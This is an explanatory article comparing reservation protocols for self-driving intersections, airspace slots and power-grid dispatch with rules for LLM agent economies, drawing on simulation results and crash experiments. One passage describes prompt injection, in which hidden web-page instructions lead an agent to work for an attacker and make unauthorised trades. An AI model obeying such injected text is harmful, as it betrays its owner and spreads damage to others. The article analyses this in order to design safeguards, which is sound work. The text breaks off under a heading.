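# Reservation protocols for traffic, airspace and power grids, and what they can teach about safe LLM agent economies

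## What is a reservation protocol, and what could AI agents take from one?

A reservation protocol is a set of rules under which a participant may use a shared resource only after a coordinator has approved its request. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes one for self-driving cars at intersections without traffic lights. An approaching car sends a request that gives its arrival time, speed, size and how hard it can accelerate and brake. A program called the intersection manager checks whether the car's path would conflict with any it has already approved, then approves or rejects the request. The car may not enter without approval, so if its request is rejected, it slows down and sends another.

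The full cycle runs from request to decision, confirmation, use and release. A confirmation usually carries conditions. The car must enter at a stated time, in a stated lane, and keep to stated limits on its acceleration. After crossing, it reports that it has finished and the manager clears the reservation. A car that cannot use its reservation cancels it. If the manager receives neither message, the reservation can expire once its time has passed. A car that hears no answer to its request must assume that it has no reservation. This is a fail-safe default, meaning that when information is missing or wrong, the participant takes the action that would, if mistaken, waste time or money rather than compromise safety.

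LLM agents are starting to interact in a similar way. These are programs in which a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, chooses actions such as sending messages, making purchases or calling other software. When agents with different owners negotiate, trade and use shared resources, they form an agent economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two AI personal assistants that want the same holiday accommodation on the same date for different users, and bid for it through a third agent. Dresner and Stone used a similar example when they compared their intersection to a hotel booking.

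### Intersections, airspace and power grids

At an intersection, the resource is space-time, a patch of asphalt for a fraction of a second, and each intersection has its own manager. A wrong grant can cause a crash within seconds, and nobody can take it back. Intersections already account for between 25% and 45% of all vehicle collisions, according to Dresner and Stone.

Airspace becomes scarce when more flights need a runway or a stretch of sky than controllers can handle. If fog cuts the number of planes an airport can land in an hour, the air traffic authority can give each inbound flight an arrival slot and hold it on the ground at its origin until a departure time that fits the slot. An airline that cancels one flight can often move another into its slot. A missed slot wastes fuel and causes hours of delay. Controllers keep planes apart through a separate layer, in which they clear individual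 movements, and if that layer also fails, hundreds of people can die.

On a power grid, the participants are mostly power plants competing to produce a certain output in a certain interval, often five minutes, over transmission lines with limited capacity. The grid operator collects their offers, looks for the cheapest combination that the lines can carry, and sends out instructions, a step known as dispatch. This confirmation both permits a plant to produce and obliges it to deliver. If the plant falls short, it may pay for the gap in settlement, a later round of payments based on what each participant promised and what it delivered. If too many plants fall short at once, the operator has to cut customers off to prevent a wider blackout.

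### Selfish, faulty and adversarial participants

Suppose a car has a confirmed reservation for the middle of an intersection from 8:15:04 to 8:15:07 but doesn't arrive in time, so other cars wait unnecessarily. The car may be faulty. Perhaps its speed sensor reads too high, so it reserved a time it couldn't meet, and its radio died before it could cancel. Or the car may be selfish, meaning that it follows the rules only when they serve its own interest and misreports when that helps it. For example, its software might book early slots that it will probably miss, because booking is free and the road ahead sometimes clears. Or the car may be adversarial, if somebody has programmed it to book slots and never use them in order to jam the crossing.

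The three cars may look the same in the manager's log, but they need different remedies. A fee for unused slots gives the selfish car a reason to claim only what it will use, but it doesn't fix a broken radio, and a saboteur may be willing to pay it. A spare radio and a second sensor help only the faulty car, since the other two have working equipment. To stop the saboteur, the manager has to detect a pattern of claims that never turn into crossings and then shut the car out. Even that fails if the car can return under a new name, or under many names at once (a Sybil attack).

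Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues drew part of this distinction some twenty years ago in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*. They separate "rational" nodes, which depart from a protocol to gain by it, from "Byzantine" nodes, which depart from it arbitrarily because they are broken, misconfigured or malicious. Grouping breakdown with malice simplifies design, since a system that survives arbitrary behaviour can do so whatever the cause. But reservation systems benefit from treating the two separately. Independent breakdowns seldom coincide, so a spare usually covers them, whereas an attacker can target a device and its spare on the same day.

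An LLM agent can become adversarial even if its owner is honest. It may read a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions (a prompt injection) and start working for the attacker. In *SoK*, a review of security in commerce between agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how such an injection can trigger an unauthorised trade and how the damage can then spread to other parts of the system. For LLM agents, "adversarial" therefore describes conduct at a given moment better than a fixed type of participant, and a background check on the owner will not reveal such conduct.

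### What a guarantee rests on

A protocol-level guarantee is a property that the rules and their enforcement secure, under stated assumptions, regardless of what software each participant runs. The intersection manager never inspects a car's software, and the car has no information about how the manager makes decisions, but cars that follow the protocol should never collide in the intersection.

The guarantee has important qualifications. Dresner and Stone exclude gross mechanical failure and events such as natural disasters. They say that no stronger guarantee is possible, because a suicidal driver can always steer into oncoming traffic. They also assume that digital signatures make undetected corruption of messages acceptably rare. The figures in each car's request must also be true, because the manager uses them to predict the car's path.

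Enforcement can replace some assumptions about how participants will behave. Nothing physically stops a car from entering a crossing without a reservation, so safety there depends on obedience. A payment service can reject every transfer that lacks a valid confirmation, so it hardly matters whether the agent was inclined to obey. This is probably the best reason to hope that reservation rules could do more for software than for cars, though it applies only to resources whose access the coordinator controls. Elsewhere, a selfish participant needs a reason to comply. In *BAR Games*, Clement, Napper and colleagues therefore require a protocol to secure its properties for every node that is not Byzantine and to ensure that rational nodes follow it.

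Some of those properties concern safety, which means that nothing bad happens, such as two cars occupying the same spot at once. Others concern liveness, which means that something good eventually happens, such as every car getting across. An observer can identify the moment safety fails, but no finite wait proves that liveness has failed, because the car might still cross later. Safety alone is easy to achieve because, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A manager that refused all requests would never grant conflicting reservations. Dresner and Stone therefore require that every car eventually cross, even if stranding it would benefit the others.

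Their requirements also include efficiency, which they measure as delay, the extra travel time that the intersection causes. They say traffic lights and stop signs already meet every other requirement on their list, so they built the reservation scheme to make traffic faster. In doing so, they set out to keep it safe even when messages are lost or the software is unknown, which is the feature that makes the scheme interesting for AI agents.

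### The case for agent infrastructure

Much work on AI safety tries to improve the agent itself, through training or instructions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that this does not fully settle how agents from different makers will deal with one another or with everybody else. The paper proposes "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact with the world. It compares improving an agent to training a driver, and agent infrastructure to the traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras that affect everyone on the road. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes an agent economy governed by executable contracts, makes the same point more directly, arguing that nobody can constrain another party's agent by prompting it.

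Chan and colleagues say this infrastructure should do three things: attribute actions to agents and the people behind them, much as a licence plate connects a car to a driver; shape interactions, for example by holding agents to their commitments; and help to detect and remedy harm. One of their remedies is the rollback, a tool that voids an agent's action afterwards. They concede that some actions cannot be undone, and that easy rollbacks could make developers and users careless. With a reservation, the check happens before the action, as it must when the action is irreversible.

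Tomašev and colleagues see speed as the pressing issue. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to supervise them live, and guardrails have to be in place beforehand. Unless something changes, they expect an agent economy to emerge by accident and to be "permeable", meaning that a crisis inside it can spread to the ordinary economy. They cite as a precedent the 2010 flash crash, a sudden market collapse that many attribute to automated trading.

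Parts of the infrastructure for agent economies now exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors, reports the strongest convergence on attribution, through identity credentials made for agents. It finds that tools for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour are less mature and mostly sit inside individual systems. Mao and colleagues report that payment protocols for agents ranged from drafts to live services in early 2026. Actual agent economies lag behind the plans for them. For *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another deliberately. Designers therefore still have time to choose the rules but little direct experience to draw on, which makes older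 systems attractive as a guide.

### Two meanings of "testbed"

One way to use traffic, airspace or the power grid as a testbed for agent economies is to replace the participants in a simulator with LLM agents. Dresner and Stone's simulator would suit this because their manager works with any driver software that follows the protocol. A researcher could use a language model as the driver and count collisions and delays. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) takes a comparable approach to economic tasks. Its benchmark, EconSafeBench, gives agents tasks such as sizing a trade or setting a wage. It tests whether they pursue their goal without breaking constraints on regulation, information, fairness or data use, so an agent that earns excellent returns can still fail.

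Such experiments give direct evidence about LLM agents, but the evidence quickly becomes outdated. *AgentCity* cites a 2024 study by Piatti and colleagues in which the best agents reached a survival rate below 54% in scenarios where they shared a resource. Models have advanced so much since then that the figure is not a reliable description of current ones.

Reservation protocols can also be a source of tested designs for LLM agents, by analogy. If a protocol secured some property among cars, airlines or power plants, and LLM agents resemble those participants in the respects that mattered, then it would secure that property among LLM agents too. The evidence that these protocols work is uneven. Airspace and grid rules have operated for decades with lives and money at stake, while Dresner and Stone demonstrated their traffic protocol in simulation.

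The second premise has some support. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, finds that only one pattern has a real safety guarantee today, in which the model proposes moves and a certified filter corrects or blocks the unsafe ones. This is close to how a driver and an intersection manager divide the work. Reservation protocols also depend less on unwritten rules, because they spell everything out. Human economies rely on such rules, but AI agents do not necessarily follow them, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes.

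The analogy fails wherever the original guarantee depended on something that is true of the participants but not of LLM agents, such as failing independently. A reserve power plant is useful because it seldom breaks down at the same time as the plant it backs up. Reid and colleagues warn that many agents can run from a single specification, so that one flaw repeats across the whole population, which makes a second copy of the same model a poor backup.

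Whether penalties would work on agents is more contested. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that an agent cannot be shamed and that prison or a fine would mean nothing to it, and proposes software contracts that release payment only on proof of completion. Chan and colleagues propose making it possible to tie an agent's actions to a person or company. Where that works, the owner pays the fine, just as the company behind a power plant does, but the analogy fails for agents that nobody can trace.

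The analogy also holds only where there is a coordinator. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations under a shared framework, and agents in open environments with no central authority. Intersections, airspace and grids all resemble the shared framework. The open internet has no coordinator, so someone would have to create that role first.

Gurney (2026) raises a broader doubt in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, arguing that familiar economic institutions suit beings who have private minds, learn skills slowly and persist as one person, and that engineered agents need not have any of these limits. Dresner and Stone reasoned similarly when they discarded the traffic light, which was designed for human eyes and reaction times. By the same reasoning, a protocol designed for cars may not suit language models.

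Reservation protocols assume that somebody can check a claim, which may be the hardest assumption to carry over to AI agents. A meter records what a power plant delivered, and a camera can show whether a car is where it reported being. When an agent says its owner approved a purchase, there is no comparable record unless someone has built a way to make one.

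## How does an intersection manager grant space and time?

An intersection manager grants a car one path through the intersection at one time. *Multiagent Traffic Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2004) described a simple version in which cars could only request or cancel a reservation and the manager could only accept or reject a request. Their full 2008 version has eight types of message, four for cars and four for the manager.

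| Message | Sender | Purpose | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Car | Asks for a reservation | Reply with Confirm or Reject |
| Change-Request | Car | Asks to swap one reservation for another | Reply with Confirm or Reject; after a Reject, the old reservation stands |
| Cancel | Car | Gives up a reservation | Reply with Acknowledge and free the space |
| Done | Car | Reports a completed crossing | Reply with Acknowledge and clear the record |
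| Confirm | Manager | Grants a reservation on stated terms | Cross on those terms or cancel |
| Reject | Manager | Refuses a request | Stay out, and wait before asking again |
| Acknowledge | Manager | Shows that a Cancel or Done arrived | Nothing further |
| Emergency-Stop | Manager | Warns of a collision or similar problem | Stop before the intersection if possible, even with a reservation |

The manager grants space and time by sending the car a Confirm message. The message specifies how early or late the car may arrive, and the manager must keep the path clear for that whole window. It also lists the accelerations the car must follow inside the intersection and how long each should last. These terms may differ from those the car requested, which makes the Confirm a counter-offer, but they still bind the car unless it cancels. In return, the manager guarantees that no cross-traffic will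 interfere with a car that follows the terms.

The Done message was optional in 2008, because a car gains nothing by sending it. *Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner, 2009) made it compulsory and simplified the rest of the protocol. It also removed the Acknowledge message. Cars now sent a Request instead of a Change-Request, and could list several proposals in it in order of preference. Each Reject now carried one of 12 codes, such as "no clear path" or "time travel", which meant the car had asked to arrive in the past.

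Dresner and Stone claim three benefits for their message design. An observer can monitor everything the cars and the manager tell each other, because it all passes through one channel. The small number of message types keeps either side from gaining unrealistic control over the other. The manager can also switch decision policies without any change to the cars, because the messages stay the same.

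The limited vocabulary could matter even more for LLM agents, which usually exchange free text. Almost every field in a Request is a number or a choice from a short list, which leaves an attacker little room to hide instructions.

### First come, first served

Under Dresner and Stone's main policy, first come, first served, the manager handles requests in order of arrival and grants each one that doesn't conflict with an earlier grant. To find conflicts, it divides the intersection into a grid of n by n tiles and records which car holds each tile at each moment. When a request arrives, the manager simulates the crossing in small time steps and notes which tiles the car would cover at each step. If another car already holds any of those tiles at the same step, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise, it reserves them all.

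Suppose a northbound car is the first to send a request, and its simulated crossing covers a tile near the centre from 4.0 to 4.5 seconds from now. The manager confirms the reservation. An eastbound car then requests a path that covers the same tile from 4.2 to 4.7 seconds. Because the two times overlap, the manager rejects the request and tells the car to wait half a second before trying again. The eastbound car brakes gently and sends a new request with a later arrival time. It would now need the tile from 5.2 to 5.8 seconds, when no other car has reserved it. The manager confirms, and the car crosses about a second later than it first requested, without having to stop.

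The manager simulates each crossing up to twice. It first assumes that the car accelerates to its top speed on entering, and if that fails, it tries a constant speed. The 2004 version allowed only constant speeds, and heavy traffic could stop completely. A car that had slowed down while waiting for a reservation crossed slowly and held its tiles for longer, which forced the next car to slow down even more.

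With a single tile, only one car can cross at a time. A finer grid lets more cars cross together, but the computing work grows with the square of n, and some finer grids perform worse. With two lanes in each direction, Dresner and Stone measured an average delay of 0.109 seconds on a 2 by 2 grid, 0.131 seconds on a 3 by 3 grid and 0.043 seconds on a 4 by 4 grid. The 3 by 3 grid was slowest because its odd number of rows creates a middle row of tiles that cars travelling in opposite directions both need, even though their paths never cross.

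Real cars never arrive exactly on time or follow a perfect line, so the manager adds margins. It keeps each tile clear for a short time before and after the car needs it, and leaves a small border around the car in case of steering errors. At the edges of the intersection it enforces a longer gap, so that a fast car doesn't run into a slow one that has just turned into the same lane.

These margins help Dresner and Stone promise that cars following the protocol will not collide in the intersection, barring gross mechanical failure and natural disasters. A designer can widen the margins to cover larger positioning errors, but no reasonable margin covers a burst tyre or failed brakes. Such failures are especially dangerous here because the manager sends cars past each other at close range. A car's software has to ignore vehicles its sensors detect in the intersection, since an ordinary near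 miss would look like an imminent crash.

### How cars at the back can block the car in front

First come, first served can go wrong when several cars wait in one lane. The front car may fail to get a reservation and slow down. The cars behind it, expecting to speed up soon, may reserve the tiles the front car needs. They can't use those reservations because the front car is in their way, and the front car can't move until they cancel. This can happen many times before the front car gets through.

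The obvious remedy is to refuse any car whose neighbour in front has no reservation, but cars do not report their positions. The manager therefore estimates each car's distance from its request:

distance = arrival speed × time until arrival

If a car expects to arrive in 4 seconds at 15 metres per second, the manager estimates that it is 60 metres away. If the manager can't find a path for that car, it sets a limit of 60 metres for the lane and immediately rejects requests from any car with a larger estimate. Each time the front car comes closer and again fails to get a reservation, the manager lowers the limit. Once the front car gets a reservation, the manager removes the limit.

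The formula assumes a constant speed, so its distance estimates are often wrong, but the errors tend to help. Suppose a car 30 metres away is stuck behind another car at 5 metres per second, but predicts that it will accelerate and arrive in 3 seconds at 15 metres per second. The formula puts it 45 metres away. This overestimate makes a refusal more likely, which is useful because cars with such optimistic predictions cause the problem. A car that has stopped at the entrance gets an estimate of zero, so no car behind it can go first. The rule relies on each car to report its figures accurately, and Dresner and Stone saw no incentive for a car to misstate them.

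### Delay compared with traffic lights and stop signs

A traffic light makes cars wait even when nobody is coming the other way. Suppose a light repeats its cycle every P seconds and is green for a share α of that time. A car that arrives at a random moment meets a red light with probability 1 − α and then waits half the red period on average, or ½(1 − α)P. Its expected delay is therefore ½(1 − α)²P. If the cycle lasts 20 seconds and the light is green half the time, the expected delay is 2.5 seconds, plus the time lost to braking and accelerating.

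In 2004 Dresner and Stone simulated an intersection with one lane in each direction, no turns, and a car from each direction about every 20 seconds. Over roughly five and a half hours of simulated time, a traffic light with a 20-second cycle delayed cars by 5.847 seconds on average and 15.5 seconds at worst. Reservations cut the average to 0.016 seconds and the maximum to 0.9 seconds, even though the manager treated the whole intersection as a single tile. In the heaviest traffic they tested, cars arrived faster than any of the lights could clear them, while reservations on a 2 by 2 grid of tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip.

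The 2008 simulator was more realistic. It had three lanes in each direction, a speed limit of 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a grid of 24 by 24 tiles, and cars that turned 10% of the time. Each run covered at least half an hour. Dresner and Stone compared reservations with an unsafe ideal in which every car drove through as if the others didn't exist. The average delay under reservations reached 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic and was never more than a second above the ideal. A stop sign added about 3 seconds to the ideal in light traffic, and more as traffic increased. A real stop sign would probably have caused even longer delays, because the simulated manager calculated exactly when each stopped car could go.

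The comparison favours reservations in some ways. The traffic-light figures come from the simpler one-lane simulator, and the lights ran on fixed cycles. Real lights can adapt to traffic, but Dresner and Stone report that one widely known adaptive system, SCOOT, cuts delays by only about 20%, far too little to close the gap. More seriously, these experiments covered a single intersection, so drivers had no choice of route and there were no neighbouring intersections to disrupt.

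### Where reservations make traffic worse

*Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) presents cases in which first come, first served does worse than a traffic light. In one, a three-lane main road crosses a one-lane side road. In each of two successive six-second intervals, six cars arrive on the main road and two on the side road, twice what the intersection can handle. A light that favours the main road lets the 12 main-road cars straight through and holds the four side-road cars for 12 seconds each, a total delay of 48 seconds. First come, first served alternates between the roads. Each side-road car that crosses blocks three lanes, and the total delay doubles to 96 seconds.

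Reservations can also break up groups of cars that well-timed lights would keep moving. Suppose six cars on a main road and two on a side road are due at an intersection at the same moment. The side road is long and clear, so its two cars can book early. The six have to pass another intersection before they can book, and by then the space is taken. They wait for the two, and the total delay is 36 seconds. With a light timed for the main road, it would have been 12.

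The worst case arises when drivers choose their own routes. In a hypothetical example, drivers can take a main road, which takes 80 seconds, or a side road, which takes 60 seconds but can carry only 1,200 cars an hour. The roads meet again at a traffic light that gives the main road 60 seconds of green for every 10 it gives the side road. Drivers on the side road would wait nearly 30 seconds on average, more than the 20 seconds they would save, so all 1,800 cars an hour take the main road.

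If reservations replace the light, that wait almost disappears and everyone prefers the side road. A queue forms before the fork and grows by 600 cars an hour for as long as the demand lasts. The manager doesn't detect the queue because traffic at its own intersection is flowing freely. To prevent the queue, it would have to delay or charge side-road cars even when nobody else wanted to cross. An agent economy with many separate coordinators could have the same problem: each coordinator could perform well by its own measures while the whole system slows down.

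Levin and colleagues then simulated three parts of the road network in Austin, Texas, using data from the regional planning authority. Travel times, in minutes per car, differed sharply.

| Part of the network | Existing controls | Reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Lamar and 38th Street, five traffic lights, full demand | 26.38 | 32.46 |
| Interstate 35, ordinary merging, 70% of full demand | 5.39 | 15.56 |
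| Downtown, 546 intersections, full demand | 15.46 | 7.51 |

At Lamar and 38th Street, cars from side roads probably held up the main road, as in the constructed examples, although reservations did better there when traffic was light. On the interstate, most of the delay was to cars trying to join, and Levin and colleagues could only guess why. Downtown, most crossing streets are similar in size, and drivers can avoid a busy intersection by taking a parallel street. The researchers replaced the tiles with larger zones of limited capacity to make simulations of this scale manageable, so the figures are approximate.

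These failures come from the first-come, first-served policy, not from reservations in general. A manager can imitate a traffic light by confirming each car for the next green period, so some reservation policy always does at least as well as the light it replaces. But most research has used first come, first served, according to the survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (Zhong, Nejad and Lee, 2020). The request format may also be part of the problem. Levin (2017) argues in *Conflict-point formulation of intersection control for autonomous vehicles* that efficiency suffers when cars must propose times and the manager can only accept or reject them. In the paper's alternative, AIM*, the manager assigns the reservations.

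### Tests on real vehicles

Physical tests began early but stayed small. Dresner and Stone describe a scheme by Kolodko and Vlacic, published in 2003, that resembled a reservation system with a single tile. It first ran on robots about 30 centimetres across with a top speed of 10 centimetres per second, and later on two-passenger vehicles that could reach 30 km/h. The scheme assumed that all vehicles would cooperate.

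Zhong and colleagues found that by 2020 researchers were still evaluating these systems mostly by computer simulation. None of the studies they reviewed set a deadline for the manager's calculations, although a real car needs its answer within seconds. One method took up to five minutes to plan the paths of four vehicles. First come, first served needs much less computation, at most two simulated crossings per request. The survey does not cover trials since 2020, so it does not show what has reached public roads by 2026. The delay figures above all come from simulations, a formula and constructed examples, not from real roads.

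Human drivers are a major obstacle to deployment. Dresner and Stone designed a version for mixed traffic that keeps traffic lights for people and lets automated cars reserve paths through a red light. They concede that it offers little advantage over ordinary lights while a significant share of drivers are human. Zhong and colleagues expect that the change to fully automated traffic could take decades.

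## What happens when a car breaks down or a message is lost?

A lost message should only delay a car. A breakdown inside the intersection is far more dangerous, because other cars may already have permission to drive through the same spot.

### Lost messages

Radio messages sometimes go missing, and the sender often can't tell. Dresner and Stone therefore have each sender make the most conservative assumption about whether its message arrived. A car that sends a Request assumes that the manager didn't receive it, so the car doesn't count on having the space. A manager that sends a Confirm assumes that the car did receive it, so the manager keeps the space clear. Losing any of the four main messages then has a mild result:

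- If a Request goes missing, the manager reserves nothing. The car hears no answer, stays out and asks again.
- If a Confirm goes missing, the manager holds a path for a car that doesn't know it may cross. The car asks again, and the first path may go unused.
- If a Reject goes missing, the car still has no reservation, so it tries again, as it would have done anyway.
- If a Cancel goes missing, the manager holds space that the car no longer wants. The car receives no Acknowledge, so it can repeat the Cancel. Meanwhile it has to act as if the Cancel arrived, because perhaps only the Acknowledge went missing and another car now has the space.

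The written rules seem to leave a gap when a car changes its reservation. Suppose a car with a slot at 8:15:04 requests 8:15:02 instead. The manager agrees, sends a Confirm and stops guaranteeing the old slot. If that Confirm is lost, the car must still follow the latest one it received, which is for 8:15:04. By then the manager may have given the space to another car. Dresner and Stone state that lost messages cannot cause collisions, but they don't discuss this case. The manager could close the gap by holding both slots until the car acknowledges the change.

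### Cars without a manager

Dresner also designed a version for quiet intersections with no manager, where a lost message can cause a collision. Each car repeatedly broadcasts a claim to a path and a time, and every car applies the same priority rules to the claims it has heard to work out who may go. A car that misses a claim may therefore enter when it shouldn't and hit the car that made the claim. Dresner requires cars to broadcast for at least half a second before entering and suggests that they relay one another's claims, but a collision remains possible if one car's radio fails completely.

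Later researchers found safer ways to do without a manager. *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (2017) presents a method for cars to agree on a crossing order and avoid collisions despite an unknown number of communication failures, without significantly increasing delay. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer and Halpern, 2024) shows that protocols run by the cars themselves can be safe and get every car across even when some cars' communications fail. Using a manager still keeps the safe default simple.

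### The crash experiments

To study breakdowns, Dresner and Stone simulated heavy traffic at intersections with three or six lanes in each direction. Cars arrived at a rate of 5 a second at the three-lane intersection and 10 a second at the six-lane one. They picked a random point in the intersection and stopped the first car to draw level with it from any side. Any car that touched a stopped car also stopped. They ran the simulation for another 60 seconds and counted the crashed cars, including the one they had stopped themselves.

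They tried this with a manager that did nothing, one that immediately stopped granting reservations, and one that also broadcast the Emergency-Stop message repeatedly. In some runs, only a fraction of the cars could receive the broadcast. The table gives the average number of crashed cars when all traffic was automated.

| Manager's response | Three lanes | Six lanes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
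| Stops granting reservations | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| Also warns cars, 20% hear | 2.44 | 3.15 |
| Also warns cars, 40% hear | 2.28 | 2.90 |
| Also warns cars, 60% hear | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| Also warns cars, 80% hear | 1.71 | 2.30 |
| Also warns cars, all hear | 1.36 | 1.77 |

When the manager did nothing, cars kept driving into the wreckage because their software ignores other vehicles in the intersection. The wrecks filled the intersection and stuck out into the approach lanes. With six lanes, cars were still crashing when the minute ended, so the 90.9 figure understates the full pile-up. When the manager stopped granting reservations, collisions ended within 15 seconds.

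Refusing new requests accounted for 98% of the total reduction with six lanes and 95% with three. It required no new message and no new behaviour from the cars. The cars would also stay out if the manager's computer or radio failed completely, because they would receive no confirmations. A payment service could similarly respond to trouble among software agents by no longer approving transfers.

The warning helped with cars that already had reservations. With six lanes, it cut the average number of additional cars in the crash from 2.23 to 0.77 when every car heard it. No other car crashed in 60% of those incidents, or in 75% with three lanes. The warning also made collisions less violent. Dresner and Stone roughly estimated damage by adding up the squares of the cars' crash speeds, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. With six lanes, refusing requests cut this total by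 a factor of more than 25, and the warning halved what remained.

### Late detection

These results assume that the manager immediately receives a signal from the crashed car. Dresner and Stone suggest sending it with a device like the one that triggers an airbag. If the car's radio is broken, the manager has to rely on roadside sensors or another car, which would probably take longer. The manager could also detect the crash from the missing Done message, but only some time later.

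Dresner and Stone delayed the manager's response by 1, 3 and 5 seconds to measure the effect of late detection. Each second of delay did about as much harm as 20% of cars not receiving the warning, so a 5-second delay was about as bad as an immediate response with no cars receiving it. When detection was late and some cars also missed the warning, the two effects added up. With much longer delays, the outcome is close to having a manager that does nothing, because most of the cars crash before it reacts.

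Khayatian, Dedinsky and colleagues note in *R2IM* that most designs assume cars will follow the manager's directions precisely, although a real car may break down, accelerate out of control or send false information about its plans. According to ASU News' *Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues* (2020), their design uses a surveillance system, such as cameras at the intersection, to detect any car that strays too far from its expected path, without waiting for the car to report a problem.

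### Why the manager can't just stop everyone

After a crash, the protocol doesn't let the manager take back the reservations it has granted, although revoking them all would be ideal. Dresner and Stone reason that a car has no incentive to acknowledge that it has lost its reservation. Without an acknowledgement, the manager can't confirm that the car will stay out of the intersection. It can only broadcast the Emergency-Stop message and must assume that no car has received it.

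For about 3 seconds after the first crash in the simulations, damage grew as fast under a manager that only refused new requests as under one that did nothing, because the cars arriving in that time already had reservations. This suggests a risk in booking far ahead, since more cars will then have permission to enter when something goes wrong.

Dresner and Stone first planned to stop every car at once, then realised that cars about to leave the intersection would stop inside it and become obstacles. In their final design, only cars that can still stop before the entrance do so. A car already inside keeps going, responds to its sensors again, and brakes only if it predicts a collision. The safe default therefore depends on how far the car has got, a problem that also affects software transactions that stop halfway.

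### Would the system be safer overall?

Dresner and Stone estimate that their system would reduce collisions at intersections by more than 80%. They assume that each accident today involves only one car, and that each accident under their system would involve 3.23, the six-lane figure when no car hears the warning. They also cite a 2002 report for the US Federal Highway Administration that blamed driver error for over 95% of accidents. If automated cars eliminated all of those, the number of crashed cars would fall to

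0.05 × 3.23 ≈ 0.16

or 16% of today's number.

Some of these assumptions make the system look worse than it probably would be. Many accidents today involve more than one car, and the simulated traffic was near the intersection's capacity. Driver error may also cause an even larger share of crashes at intersections than elsewhere.

Other assumptions make the estimate too optimistic. The remaining 5% counts only the vehicle and road problems that cause accidents in today's traffic, which Dresner and Stone note has generous margins for error. A car that stalls at an ordinary junction may just hold up the drivers behind it, but in a reservation system another car could hit it within seconds, so more breakdowns would turn into accidents. The estimate also leaves out crashes caused by faulty driving software, although Dresner and Stone list software errors as a possible cause.

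Detection matters even more. If managers never detected breakdowns, each would involve an average of 90.9 cars, and about 4.5 times as many cars would crash as today (0.05 × 90.9 ≈ 4.5). By the same arithmetic, the system would lose its advantage if managers missed about one breakdown in five.

The experiments also covered only one kind of failure, a car that stops dead. *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dresner and Stone, 2008), a workshop paper on the same experiments, leaves locked steering, burst tyres, stuck accelerators and failed brakes to future work. So the 80% figure is best treated as what the system might achieve with prompt detection and nearly faultless software.

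### Planning escape routes in advance

In *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (2012), Au, Fok, Stone and colleagues objected that the system "is not fail-safe" when cars break down. They argue that the earlier safety measures keep new cars out but don't coordinate those already inside or too close to stop. Suppose a car loses power in the middle of the intersection and the car behind it has to swerve. If it swerves left, it may hit an oncoming car that it wrongly expected to turn. If it needs to swerve right and a slow car is in the way, it can't avoid a crash.

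Their solution is to plan escape routes before letting a car in. When a request arrives, the manager simulates the crossing as usual. It then takes a list of possible failures, such as a burst tyre, a stuck accelerator or a loss of power, and predicts where the car would go if each one happened at each moment of the crossing. For every case, it looks for instructions that would keep the other cars from hitting anything. Each of those cars can either continue as planned or turn by up to 60 degrees to either side and brake. If the manager can't find a workable plan for every case, it rejects the request. Otherwise, it reserves the space for the escape routes along with the car's own path. Different plans can share space because the manager will carry out only one.

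The search can be slow. Each car has eight options, one to continue and seven ways to turn or brake, so n cars have 8ⁿ combinations. Four cars have 4,096 combinations, and eight cars have almost 17 million. Au and colleagues expect the number of cars in the intersection to stay small enough for the search to be manageable.

Au and colleagues state a theorem that the method handles every failure on the list for which a valid plan exists, but they omit the proof for lack of space. The guarantee applies only if the manager detects the failure within a fixed time and no second car fails at nearly the same moment. It also doesn't protect a car following the broken one so closely that it crashes before the plan begins. For any other failure, cars still have to improvise. They see no obvious way to prevent collisions in general, short of letting only one car into the intersection at a time.

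Au and colleagues tested the idea with two small robot cars approaching an intersection at right angles. Both crossed safely when nothing went wrong. When the researchers cut the first robot's motors in the middle of the intersection, the second one ran into it. With evasion planning switched on, the first robot reported its failure, and the second followed an instruction to turn left and avoided a collision. This shows that a car can carry out such a plan, but the test didn't address how to detect a failure that the broken car doesn't report. The researchers also left open how much extra delay the reserved escape space would cause.

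Many of these simplifications persist. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of how automated cars handle emergencies, finds that most methods still rely on idealised assumptions about fault detection, vehicle control and communication. Physical tests are also still small. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) demonstrates non-stop crossing without traffic lights, but on a scaled-down testbed.

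## Can a driver gain by misreporting, and do payments prevent it?

Some reservation rules reward drivers who misreport. Payments can remove the reward, but only under assumptions that fit real traffic poorly. Dresner and Stone wrote that under their own rules, vehicles "have no incentive to misrepresent" their arrival time and speed. Under first come, first served, a car that asks for 8:15:02 but can't arrive until 8:15:04 can at best win a slot it can't use.

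They noted that cars could lie about their positions, and they wanted a secret key or a similar check to stop ordinary cars from posing as ambulances. Because cancelling is free, a car can also book early just in case, as an operator might with scarce airspace.

### How a false time can help

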